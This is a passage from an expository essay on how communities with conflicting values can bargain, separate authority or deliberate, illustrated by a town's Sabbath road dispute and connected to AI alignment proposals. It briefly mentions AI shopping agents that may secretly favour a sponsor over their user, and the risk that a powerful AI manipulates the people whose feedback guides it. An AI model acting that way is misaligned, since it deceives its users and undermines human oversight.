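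Now suppose the secular residents have a majority on the council and can build the centre without anyone's consent. The disagreement point becomes −1 for the religious side and +5 for the secular side. Closing the road would still be worth 6 to the religious residents and cost the secular residents 2, but the religious side can no longer trade its consent to the centre for the closure. If payments are impossible, the road stays open. If they are possible, the Nash solution is for the religious side to pay 4, which leaves each side 2 better off than without a deal. If the religious residents had the majority instead and could close the road alone, the secular side would pay.

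| What happens without a deal | Who pays | Religious residents end with | Secular residents end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open road, no centre** | Religious side pays 1 | +4 | +4 |
| **Secular majority builds the centre** | Religious side pays 4 | +1 | +7 |
| **Religious majority closes the road** | Secular side pays 3 | +8 | 0 |

In every row the town closes the road during prayers and builds the centre, and the total gain is 8. Bargaining is attractive because the groups can reach the same efficient policies from very different starting points. But the religious residents may end up with anything from 1 to 8. Nash's rule takes the disagreement point as given, so a community that thinks the council's powers are unfair has good reason to think the resulting bargain is also unfair.

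### Threats

A community can also improve its bargaining position by making the alternative to agreement worse. Suppose secular drivers threaten to sound their horns outside the synagogue every Saturday unless they get a better deal. Carrying out the threat would make the religious residents worse off by 6 and the drivers by 1. If both sides believe the drivers would do it, the disagreement point is −6 and −1, and the Nash payment from the religious side rises from 1 to 3.5 without the drivers having to carry out the threat.

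The youth centre also strengthened the secular side's position, but the secular residents wanted it for its own sake, whereas they would sound their horns only to put pressure on the other side. It is similarly unclear whether Kaufman's neighbour really wants a second storey or is only threatening to build one.

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discussed such cases in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI. In their example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, Bob may think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. Moorhouse and MacAskill expected enormous future gains from moral trade, but thought that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of that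 value if bad outcomes are worse than good ones are good, or take fewer resources to produce. Scrupulous people may also be at a disadvantage because they are less willing to make threats.

The obvious remedy is a law against threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubted that every party would agree to an effective one, though they acknowledged they had not studied the question closely. In the town, the council can ban the horns fairly easily. It will have more trouble with a threat to do something lawful, such as hold a noisy festival, because some residents may want the festival for its own sake.

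### Bets between worldviews

Groups that disagree about facts can also gain by betting. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch considered two parties, such as rival nations, that might build one machine to serve both. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates his result with an example about a cake.

Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake they haven't yet seen. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects

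0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

Neither cares about the colour, but both prefer a rule that depends on it.

The economist John Harsanyi showed that when people share the same beliefs, a policy that cannot be improved for one person without hurting another maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch proved that fixed weights are not enough when beliefs differ. The machine has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the machine has since observed. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and she gave red a probability of 0.9 while he gave it 0.1. If the cake is red, her wishes then count nine times as much as his, and the robot gives her the whole cake.

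Alice and Bob cannot both be right to expect 27. Whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while halving the cake would have given them a total of 40. A bystander who thought both colours equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them 15, and would advise both to refuse it. The bet is good only according to the beliefs they hold when they make it. Critch assumed that the parties know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own.

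That assumption suits many religious disagreements, but the bet also needs something the machine can observe. A believer who thinks God commanded the Sabbath may predict the same traffic, weather and crime as an atheist. If both give the same probability to everything the machine sees, its observations never change their relative weights. Claims about life after death raise the same problem because no machine in the town will observe the result.

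Some related claims are easier to test. Suppose the religious residents are 80 per cent sure that the youth centre will reduce attendance at Saturday prayers by at least a tenth, and the secular residents are 80 per cent sure that it won't. They agree that whoever is wrong will pay the other side 3. Each side expects to gain

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8

The religious residents would then accept the centre even with the road open, because their expected gain of 1.8 is more than the 1 they would lose from the centre. But if they are wrong, they will be 4 worse off in total. A few families could also decide the outcome of the bet by staying at home.

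A machine that followed Critch's rule would change each community's influence over every decision, so a religious community that predicted attendance poorly could lose some of its say over the road. A separate bet at fixed stakes would at least limit the loss. Betting can help the town with disputes about consequences, but it can't test whether the day is holy.

### Goods that serve more than one value

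Groups can look for something that serves both their values instead of trading one thing for another. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such a thing a hybrid good. If one group cares about bliss and another about wisdom, they could build one society whose members are very happy and very wise, rather than divide their resources between two. In the town, a square without traffic might suit both people walking to prayers and secular parents with small children. The youth centre is less promising, because a room cannot be under religious supervision and free of it at the same time.

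People with similar values may find it especially hard to create a hybrid good. In another of the paper's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods and agree that no single act can honour both. Claudia cares mostly about the environment, and Annie and Bob would each probably gain more by trading with her than with each other. By the same reasoning, a religious community might find it easier to settle with secular neighbours who want a road than with another religion that wants the same shrine.

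Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) adds that hybrid goods offer limited gains if each group always values twice the resources twice as much. Two groups with equal resources can at most double what each achieves, even if their hybrid good is almost perfect by both groups' standards. A hundredfold gain would require a good that is close to ideal for a hundred different value systems.

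A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Its potential gains are larger because everyone who shares the aim values each person's contribution. Suppose a thousand households in the town, religious and secular, each value a dollar spent on a hospice as much as a cent spent on themselves. None will pay for it alone. If each gives $100, the hospice gets $100,000, which every household values as much as $1,000 for itself. Although no household cares much about the hospice, each gets something it values at ten times what it paid.

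The difficulty is the free-rider problem. The households could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them join, but one refusal would void it. If 90 per cent were enough, each household would have a reason to sign only if it thought its own signature might be decisive, which is unlikely in a large group. Forethought found no voluntary scheme that reliably solved this problem, and concluded that governments should probably keep the power to tax people for such goods.

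Taxation would be a suitable way to fund the hospice, since both communities want it. It is less suitable for the youth centre, because the religious residents would have to pay for something they think is wrong. If two groups' values have nothing in common, there is no shared good to fund. A coalition may also spend its money on something that outsiders consider harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

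### AI agents as negotiators

Many of the town's possible deals would never happen because people would have to find one another, agree on terms and check that everyone complied. Economists call the money and effort this takes transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining took little money or effort, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute without regulation. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes giving everyone an AI agent to bargain for them. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity.

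In one of his examples, a child on a street has asthma, so the family's agent sets a high price for diesel lorries. A delivery company's agent either pays it or sends the lorry another way. The neighbours want a woman in labour to get through, so their agents charge her nothing. On the town's road, similar agents could charge drivers more during prayers, exempt the nurse who lives there, and put the money towards the youth centre. They might also find swaps like the one between Bar-Ilan Street and Yam Suf Street.

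Krier knew that some residents might demand an absurd price to extract more money. He suggested that residents form a bargaining club, in which each household privately states the least it would accept and software turns the answers into one offer. He argued that exaggeration would be pointless, because everyone gets the same price and a high demand might prevent the deal. That holds for most households, but if everyone must agree, the household with the highest demand may be able to raise the price for all of them.

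He also proposed that people who repeatedly name very high prices should pay a fee or lose some of their voting weight. This could deter bluffing, but it would also penalize a family that sincerely put a very high price on the Sabbath. Some families would refuse to name any price.

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), also expects AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically, but leaves open whether people would be better off overall. Cheap agents might flood markets with offers and make prices harder to compare. Even if using an agent makes sense for each person, the combined result may be poor.

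Shahidi and colleagues also worried that an agent might not know what its user wants. Someone selling a house mostly cares about the price and how long the sale takes, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, including schools, neighbours and the commute. Small mistakes in describing these can lead to a bad choice. A religious resident's wishes about the Sabbath are more like the buyer's, because they may depend on who is driving, why, how visibly, and whether the council appears to approve. An agent that learns only how much noise the resident will tolerate could agree to a deal that the resident finds offensive.

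An agent may also serve someone other than its user. *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, an article from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a customer who is pleased with a deal but cannot tell whether the agent found the best offer or favoured a sponsor. Neighbours who distrust each other would have more reason to worry about this, especially if both used agents from the same company.

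Making bargaining easier would not settle who has to pay whom. Krier accepted that somebody must first determine whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and that the choice affects who ends up richer. A poor community may sell its quiet for a low price because it needs the money, even if it values the quiet highly. He would start from existing law, leave changes to democratic politics, and have courts enforce the agents' contracts.

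He also wanted the agents to use prices for commercial matters and equal votes for community values. He gave the character of a neighbourhood as an example of a community value, but elsewhere he described a developer buying the residents' consent to an ugly building. The town could treat the Sabbath road as a traffic problem and let drivers pay to use it, or as a question about the quarter's character and have the residents vote. If there is a vote, someone still has to decide whether to include the drivers.

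## Separate authority and shared rules without shared reasons

The town's two communities could avoid some of these votes by making fewer decisions together. If each community runs its own schools, neither has to outvote the other on what children learn. They cannot divide the road this way, but people may be able to obey the same rule about it for different reasons.

### Three versions of separation

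A modus vivendi is a peace that each side keeps because it prefers peace to conflict, without sharing the other's moral reasons. The political philosopher John Gray made it an ideal in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). He argued that some liberals tolerate other ways of life while hoping that reason will eventually lead everyone to the best one, and he wanted them to give up that hope. "We do not need common values in order to live together in peace," he wrote, because common institutions are enough.

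This rests on value pluralism, the view that there are many kinds of good life and that nobody can rank all of them. A professional soldier and a carer in a leprosarium both meet real human needs, but nobody can fully live both lives. Even a shared value can support conflicting claims. Returning stolen land to its owners' heirs may be unjust to families who have worked it for generations, and Gray thought both claims could be right. He still believed that some evils are universal and that some regimes are thoroughly illegitimate, so he was not a relativist.

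Under Gray's ideal, the two communities need only obey the common institutions day to day. In arguing for it, though, he wanted people to welcome the variety of ways of life, and a resident who believes that God's law binds the whole town will not welcome Saturday traffic as another way to flourish. She can accept the peace, but for her own reasons. The political theorist Pratap Bhanu Mehta raised a different doubt in *Pluralism After Liberalism* (1997), arguing that any half-decent modus vivendi under modern conditions would look more like liberalism than Gray supposed.

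Robert Nozick reached a similar conclusion from libertarian premises in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He starts with a thought experiment, which Bader reconstructs in *The framework for utopia*. Everyone can create a world by imagining it, and the inhabitants can leave for worlds they imagine in turn. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. People with different values would settle in different worlds, so there is no single utopia. In real life people form communities instead, and Nozick wanted a minimal state to protect those communities from attack and to protect each person's freedom to join or leave them.

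The communities could be as strict as their members liked. A religious community could close all its own streets on the Sabbath and require everyone who joined to observe it. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) quotes Nozick as saying that perhaps no community would choose to be libertarian.

Nozick distrusted anyone who claimed to know the best society for everybody. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, he distinguished utopians by how they treat people who don't share their vision. Existential utopians are content to live it themselves, missionary utopians try to persuade everyone else, and imperialistic utopians are willing to use force. His framework lets missionaries preach but bars imperialists from imposing their vision, and he admitted that it could not satisfy the imperialists. He suspected that some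 socialists were tempted to use force because they expected few volunteers; in Israel in the 1970s, about 6 per cent of adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thought even Nozick's minimal state was too extensive. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he warned that its taxes might ruin communities that produce little surplus, and that a state guaranteeing the right to leave would have to decide what the guarantee required. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) summarizes his picture of society as an archipelago, in which the liberal society is the sea and the associations are islands. Each association makes and enforces its own rules, and people who won't comply leave or are excluded.

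Kukathas (2001) tested this idea by imagining two societies that both begin with the principle that nobody may use force except in defence. In the Federation of Liberty the principle applies between groups, so outsiders leave a community alone however it treats its members. In the Union of Liberty it applies to everyone, so no community may restrict people who haven't agreed to it. The Federation could end up tolerating slavery. The Union would need a central court with the final word on what liberty means, and the most powerful groups would probably capture it.

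Kukathas disliked both results but thought the Federation "arguably preferable", because he didn't want to control abuses of power by creating a greater power. He pointed out that the most libertarian constitution the world had known, that of the United States, had coexisted with slavery. His version places the fewest demands on a community's leaders, but its neighbours have to tolerate the most, including practices they may consider cruel.

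### Sharing out power in the town

Gray, Nozick and Kukathas say little about who would run the council. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), the political scientist Arend Lijphart identified four devices that had helped divided countries such as the Netherlands remain democratic. Suppose that 40 per cent of the town is religious and the council has 20 seats.

| Lijphart's device | How the town might use it |
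|---|---|
| **Shared executive** | Leaders of both communities run the council together, whoever wins the election |
| **Mutual veto** | Either community can block a decision that threatens its vital interests |
| **Proportionality** | The religious residents get 8 seats and about 40 per cent of council jobs and grants |
| **Group autonomy** | Each community runs its own schools and youth clubs |

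These devices work well for the youth centre. If the town has $100,000 for young people, the secular residents can spend $60,000 on a centre that opens on Saturdays and the religious residents can spend the other $40,000 as they please, so nobody has to pay for something they think is wrong.

The road dispute is harder to settle because both communities need the same road, so autonomy doesn't help. A veto protects the religious residents from a secular majority, which improves their disagreement point. But it also protects the existing rule. If the road is open now, the drivers can veto any closure and lose nothing by waiting. The shared executive still has to find a bargain, and its members have to persuade their own followers to accept it.

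Somebody must also decide which interests are vital. If each community decides for itself, it can veto even trivial decisions, such as the colour of the benches. Lijphart thought groups would use the veto sparingly because the other side has one too, and that merely having it would make a minority feel safer. His scheme also works best when everyone belongs clearly to one group. Gray observed that many people belong to several ways of life at once. Israelis who call themselves traditional were divided over Sabbath buses, and they would have no obvious bloc on the council.

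The political economist Elinor Ostrom preferred to divide authority by problem. She, her husband Vincent and other colleagues studied polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority overlap and each makes some decisions independently. Their work on American police in the 1970s found that small forces patrolled at least as well as large ones, but large forces had an advantage in running crime laboratories. They concluded that the right size for an authority depends on its task.

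In the town, a council for the religious quarter could set the rules for its side streets. The town council could control the main road, and a regional authority could build the ring road and keep a route open for ambulances. A court could hear complaints about all three. The nurse who lives in the quarter would vote there as a resident, without having to say whether she was religious. Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation, also found that lasting arrangements tended to have monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. A driver who ignored the closure once might get a warning.

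When authorities overlap, a side that loses with one can appeal to another, which may keep it from turning to violence. Overlap can also leave people unsure who is in charge, as in Bnei Brak, where a driver and the municipality disagreed about whether the municipality had told him to block the road.

### One rule, different reasons

The political philosopher John Rawls thought that a modus vivendi was too fragile. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he compared it to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. A prudent negotiator makes sure that neither state would gain by breaking the treaty, but each remains ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions change. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Rawls argued that if they tolerated each other while evenly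 matched, they would stop as soon as one side became dominant.

Rawls instead proposed an overlapping consensus, in which each group endorses the same political principles on moral grounds of its own. The principles cover society's main institutions and leave aside the meaning of life. He illustrated this with three kinds of citizen. A religious believer supports basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill supports them because he values autonomy or individuality. A third has no wider theory but thinks that fair political cooperation normally outweighs whatever conflicts with it. Rawls compared the shared principles to theorems that people can derive from different premises.

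To tell such a consensus from a truce, Rawls asked whether each group would still support the principles if it became dominant. Suppose the religious residents grow from 40 to 70 per cent of the town. If they settled for closing the road during prayers only because they lacked the votes for more, they will now close it all day. If they believe that forcing others to keep the Sabbath has no religious worth, they may leave the timetable as it is. Secular views can fail the same test. Rawls worried that a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare, might find that the best way to do so was to suppress some people's liberties.

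He did not expect society to unite around one religion or philosophy, because free people will go on disagreeing and only an oppressive state could hold them to a single doctrine. But he did want citizens to share some ways of arguing about basic justice, relying on common sense and uncontroversial science. In that discussion, the town's residents could cite a traffic count, but not a verse of scripture that only half of them accept.

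Rawls admitted that an overlapping consensus is sometimes impossible until people's beliefs change. He later described how a truce might develop into such a consensus, and *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) goes through the stages. In his account, people first accept democratic institutions because civil conflict would be worse. If the institutions work well for long enough, people get used to compromise, see others doing their part and begin to trust them. Eventually they come to value the principles for their own sake.

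That account needs the truce to last a long time, and Basu argued that it can. Unlike two states bound by a treaty, citizens of a democracy have a government over them, and they know from the start that control of it will change hands. A party that loses an election can accept defeat because it expects to win another, and no party can overthrow the system without enough people to help it. Citizens even have a selfish reason to defend their opponents' rights, if they expect others to defend theirs in return. On this view, the truce allows for changes in the balance of power, so such a change doesn't automatically end it.

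The argument is much weaker when the same group is always in the majority. A religious community with a permanent 70 per cent majority has little need for secular allies unless a national court or a wider electorate can restrain it. Without that restraint, Rawls's question about what the community believes matters a great deal.

The philosophers Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier thought that Rawls still asked people to share too much. In *The Roles of Religious Conviction in a Publicly Justified Polity* (2009), they argued for convergence justification, in which a rule is justified if each person has a sufficient reason of their own to accept it, even if no two people have the same reason. One resident may want the road closed because of a commandment and another because she worries about children crossing it. They don't have to find each other's reasons persuasive, but each has to recognise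 the other's as a genuine reason for someone with those beliefs.

Gaus and Vallier argued that a religious commandment cannot by itself justify a rule to people who reject the commandment, but it can give a believer sufficient reason to reject a rule that others want. Each person compares a proposed rule with having no rule on the subject. Suppose the town could close the road for two hours, seven hours or the whole Sabbath, and that without a rule there will be fights every week. The religious residents prefer any of the closures to the fights. The secular residents would accept two or seven hours, but would rather have the fights than lose the whole day. The two-hour and seven-hour closures are therefore justified, and the all-day closure is not. Convergence doesn't determine which of the two the town should adopt, so it still needs a vote or some other procedure.

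A youth centre paid for by everyone would fail this test if the religious residents would rather have no centre. Many other public programmes would fail for similar reasons, and Gaus accepted that his approach favoured limited government. Secular residents who think the town owes its teenagers somewhere to go may fairly see that as a bias. A package that both funded the centre and closed the road might pass, so whether the centre is allowed can depend on whether the town treats the two measures as one rule.

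People also agree without settling on a justification. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Some people want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because the species may yield medicines. Both groups can support the same law without discussing their reasons. Judges with rival theories of liberty can likewise agree that today's case resembles an earlier one. Sunstein thought their silence about these theories was a form of respect, because the losing side learns that it lost the case, not that its deepest beliefs are wrong. The town council could publish the closure hours without saying whether the day is holy.

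This leaves the council poorly prepared for the next case, such as a request to close the road for a weekday funeral or to exempt silent electric cars. A resident who supported the original closure for the sake of pedestrians will answer differently from one who supported it for the sake of the Sabbath. Jerusalem's committee had the same trouble with its condition about "the current status quo". Groups that share rules but not reasons need someone they trust to interpret those rules, even more than groups that share both.

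### Many communities, many machines

In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues apply these ideas to AI. They criticize an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which is that rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They argue that extrapolated volition and much other work on giving AI good values rely on this assumption. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a consistent geometry that suits the surface of a sphere better than a flat page.

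They offer several reasons for dropping it. They think deep disagreements have survived more education, information and time, though this claim needs evidence. They also argue that people learn most of their norms from others without learning what the norms are for. A community may punish people for breaking a "silly rule" just as it does for breaking one that holds the community together, so its members may be unable to tell the two kinds of rule apart by thinking about them. Finally, they fear that a search for the one correct set of values will become coercive, because whoever conducts it may dismiss people who reason differently.

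The comparison with geometry shows only that a theory can do without the axiom, not that people would fail to converge. Leibo and colleagues call that an empirical question, and their practical argument doesn't depend on the answer. Even if the town's two communities would agree after a thousand years of reflection, an AI system that both use next year will have to deal with them while they still disagree.

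Leibo and colleagues replace shared values with appropriateness, a community's sense of what people should and shouldn't do in a particular setting. In the 2024 paper, they explain that communities maintain it through approval and disapproval, from a raised eyebrow to a prison sentence. People may follow a rule they dislike because they think the judge had the right to decide, fear the police, benefit from the system as a whole, or comply out of habit. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that these pressures can also stabilise bad behaviour.

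The 2025 paper proposes four design principles for AI:

- Contextual grounding means giving a system enough information about its surroundings to behave suitably. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians and wrong from one that handles technical support. In the town, the system would need to know when the Sabbath begins.
- Community customisation lets each community shape the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
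- Continual adaptation means that a system goes on learning from approval and disapproval after its release.
- Polycentric governance divides decisions among users, developers, platforms and regulators, much as Ostrom's scheme divides the roads.

All these systems could still use one general model, with its provider maintaining basic safety limits and others adapting it for each setting. The religious school's assistant might then refuse to answer a question about dating that the youth centre's assistant would answer. Leibo and colleagues think a single assistant for everybody would have to be bland enough for the least forgiving audience.

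Their scheme has drawbacks, some of which they admit. A system that knows its surroundings well has to collect a lot of personal information, so they call for strong privacy protection. They also consider the risk that a powerful AI would manipulate the people whose approval is supposed to guide it. They propose spreading the feedback among many independent sources that resist manipulation, but this is more a goal than a method. The phrase "within limits set by the wider society" doesn't specify where those limits should be, which is the question that divides the town.

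### Groups that live intermingled

Separation is easiest to imagine when the groups live on different islands, but real communities constantly affect one another. For example, the quarter's quiet depends on where other people drive. Bader points out that this is one of the main differences between real communities and Nozick's imaginary worlds, which have no contact with each other.

Private groups can also dominate a place without breaking any rule of free association. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical white association that ostracises a family and any white person who refuses to join in. Each member is only choosing whom to associate with, but together they can create something like apartheid. If the town's largest employers, landlords and shops all belonged to one community, the other could be in a similar position.

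Defenders of separation can reply that authority doesn't have to follow territory. Lijphart's group autonomy can apply to people wherever they live, so two families in the same building can belong to different school systems. This works for schools, clubs and religious courts, but not for noise or traffic. Ostrom's approach gives decisions about those to a body that includes everyone they affect, and that body will need rules both communities accept. Similarly, a ban on discrimination in jobs and housing would prevent the boycott, though it would somewhat limit freedom of association.

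Groups that live apart may also become worse at running the few things they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* describes the argument that gated communities and segregated suburbs leave people few places to develop trust, so a society may need to mix its housing deliberately. But Bnei Brak is a reason not to expect too much from mixing alone, because Haredi and secular buyers became neighbours there before anyone had settled the rules.

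### The baker and the wedding cake

Suppose a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. He sees this as staying out of something he believes is wrong, while the couple see it as being denied service because of someone else's religion. Leibo and colleagues chose this example because people disagree about it so strongly. They note that other groups also apply their norms to outsiders. Environmental campaigners seek laws that bind everyone, and social media companies enforce one set of rules on billions of users. Leibo and colleagues don't think a society can simply reject all attempts to do this, and they want institutions to manage them.

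Courts have settled some of these conflicts on narrow grounds. In Northern Ireland, the Christian owners of Ashers Bakery refused to make a cake with a slogan supporting gay marriage. They said they objected to the message, not the customer, and in 2018 the UK Supreme Court accepted the distinction. Under a rule like this, a baker must sell his ordinary cakes to everyone but may refuse to write words he rejects. The rule helps much less when the occasion itself carries the message, as many religious bakers believe it does with a wedding cake.

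The US Supreme Court avoided the general question in *Masterpiece Cakeshop v. Colorado Civil Rights Commission* (2018). It ruled for a baker by seven votes to two because state officials had been hostile to his religion, and left open what should happen if officials were more respectful. This was close to what Sunstein described, because judges who disagreed about religious liberty could agree that the officials had been hostile. But later bakers and couples learned little about their rights from the ruling.

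Convergence doesn't settle the dispute either, because what it justifies depends on the starting point, much as the outcome of a bargain depends on the disagreement point. If the town starts with no law about whom shops must serve, the baker has a religious reason to reject one, so the law is unjustified as it applies to him. If it starts with equal access to shops, the couple have good reason to reject an exemption. Gaus and Vallier start with no rule, which favours the baker. Someone who thinks that equal access is part of being a citizen will object to that choice.

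The number of bakeries also matters. According to the encyclopedia entry on association, after the US Supreme Court allowed the Boy Scouts to exclude James Dale because he was gay, new scouting groups formed with more open policies. They lacked the old organisation's prestige but gave people another group to join. If the town has ten other bakeries, the couple can easily find a cake, although the refusal may still humiliate them. If the town has only one bakery, the refusal does them much more harm. The council could reasonably grant an exemption in the first case and deny it in the second, provided that someone keeps track of how many bakeries there are.

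### People who cannot easily leave

Separation protects each group from the others, but it may not help someone whose own group mistreats her. Kukathas acknowledged that his Federation might contain women raised to believe they had no choice about their roles, and labourers with debts they could never repay. Outsiders could shelter anyone who escaped and would have no duty to send her back, but they could not go in to get her. They could also broadcast information about life outside, though the community would be free to block the signal.

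In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), Kukathas treated a person as free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains her. By this standard, the wife in the encyclopedia entry's example is free to leave, though she is extremely poor, terrified of the outside world and psychologically tormented by her husband. Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience, but conclude in *Living According to Conscience* (2021) that his theory does not do so adequately.

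The political theorist William Galston set a higher standard with four conditions. People must know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing and able to act on their own judgement, and have the skills to take part in another way of life. A teenager in the religious quarter might see secular people every day and still fail the last condition if his school taught him nothing that an outside employer wants. Bader's point about the difficulty of leaving applies here too. People may all stay in a community because they are content or because leaving is too hard.

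Nozick wrote that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but did not say how. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* replies that communities have to trade with outsiders, so they have good reason to teach useful skills and will pick up information about the wider world. It adds that if they fail, their grown children could sue them for damages. But the lawsuit would come after childhood, and only someone who already knew about courts would be likely to bring it.

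Requiring an adequate education seems more effective, but it involves the state in how a community raises its children. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about age 14. Critics argue that this denies the children futures they might have chosen. Kukathas's best reply is that an authority with the power to keep those futures open can abuse it. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government has barred people under 18 from mosques and kept children's native language out of classrooms, and it has defended these measures partly as a way of keeping the children's options open. The risk of abuse is a strong reason to keep education requirements narrow and let independent courts review them, but a much weaker reason to have no requirements at all.

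Leaving is also the wrong remedy for many people. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that women should have a real say within their communities as well as a way out. The freedom to leave the Church doesn't help a devout Catholic woman who wants more authority within it, and a mother may be unable to leave her community without abandoning people who depend on her. But if the state guarantees members a say, it has to interfere with how the group governs itself, which separation was supposed to prevent.

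This problem affects even the youth clubs, which seemed the easiest part of Lijphart's scheme. The secular club may be the only place where a religious fifteen-year-old can find out how other people live, so the town has to decide whether her parents can keep her out. If the religious school has its own AI assistant, someone also has to decide whether it must answer when she asks how to leave.

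## Deliberation and blended volition

The two communities can't each apply their own rule to the same fifteen-year-old, and mutual vetoes would only preserve whatever rule the town already has for her Saturdays. Supporters of deliberation would bring parents, teachers and perhaps some teenagers together to work out a new rule, and they expect people to revise some of their wishes in the process.

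### From aggregated to blended volition

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed two alternatives to CEV. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he retold the story of Fred and Steve with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred wants to marry Susie. An AI looks into his mind and finds that she reminds him of his mother and that he hopes to outgrow lust. It predicts that the marriage would disgust a wiser Fred, so it concludes that marrying Susie is not part of his volition.

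Goertzel thought most people would be wary of a machine that told them this. In his view, part of being Fred is discovering for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. The example is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because humanity as a whole may not want to manage Fred's love life. But Goertzel's complaint about skipping the process of growing up also applies to larger decisions.

Aggregated volition starts from the goals and beliefs people have now. Goertzel kept the two together because goals often depend on beliefs, as when a resident opposes the youth centre because she thinks it will draw teenagers away from prayers. The AI looks for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs.

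These criteria conflict. Including every family's exceptions would bring the set closer to what people want but make it less compact. Goertzel left open how to weigh the criteria, how to average, and how to measure evidence. He accepted that groups would argue for different settings, and suspected that CEV would have just as many settings if anyone specified it in detail.

He also had some evidence that extrapolation could go wrong. In experiments with a reasoning program, he started with inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time. The program sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from the original ones, even when a consistent set existed close to them. He acknowledged that this was not the same as CEV.

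Aggregated volition might preserve a vice that most people share. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) gives the example of Bob Jones, who often wants to kill all Martians but aspires to be non-violent. CEV would drop the wish because of Bob's own aspiration, whereas aggregated volition would drop it only because few other people share it. Goertzel conceded that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side. The religious residents have the opposite worry, that aggregation might discard their wishes about the Sabbath because those are uncommon too. A commenter on the 2010 post pointed out that a desire that matters greatly to a minority should sometimes outweigh a weaker one held by the majority.

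Readers also took "aggregated" to mean "averaged", which Goertzel had not intended. He and Pitt therefore renamed the idea coherent blended volition. They borrowed the notion of a conceptual blend from the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner. A blend combines selected parts of two ideas into a new whole. A houseboat, for example, has the rooms of a house and the hull of a boat, so it is not an average of the two.

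Suppose the religious residents, who are 40 per cent of the town, want the road closed for all 25 hours of the Sabbath, and the secular residents want no closure. The weighted average is 10 hours, which would barely help the worshippers if those hours fell overnight. To find a blend, the residents would first ask what each side cares about most. Perhaps the religious residents want quiet and a visible sign that the day is different, while the secular residents want to get around without a religious authority's permission. They might close the road to traffic on Saturday mornings so that worshippers and families with pushchairs can walk there, and run a free minibus along the ring road.

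The religious residents may well object to a council bus on the Sabbath. If they do, the proposal fails, because Goertzel and Pitt required every party to agree that the blend keeps enough of the essence of its own view. Averaging has no such test. But the test gives each party a veto, and vetoes usually favor whichever side likes the present rule.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to combine their values themselves, through long exchanges with others they would not normally meet. Their model was a method that Adam Kahane and others used in South Africa as apartheid was ending, in which opponents explored possible futures together in great detail. Talking about concrete situations helps people move beyond slogans, and working on a shared story helps them form bonds. An AI might eventually moderate such discussions. Goertzel and Pitt thought such a moderator would be much easier to build than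 a machine for CEV, and they saw no strong reason to believe that extrapolated wishes would converge. But they also had no proof that an acceptable blend exists for every dispute.

### Tang's and Zhukeepa's hopes

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, discussed blended volition in a 2025 conversation with an AI safety researcher who writes as plex. She understood it as a way for people with irreducibly different preferences to find terms on which they can live and let live. She expected extrapolation to drive them further apart. She argued that moral questions are easier in a small community, so each community should settle its own and pass disputes with its neighbours up one level, much as Ostrom proposed. An AI could act as a facilitator loyal to the relationship between people rather than to any one of them. It might translate between one group's talk of "climate justice" and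 another's talk of "creation care".

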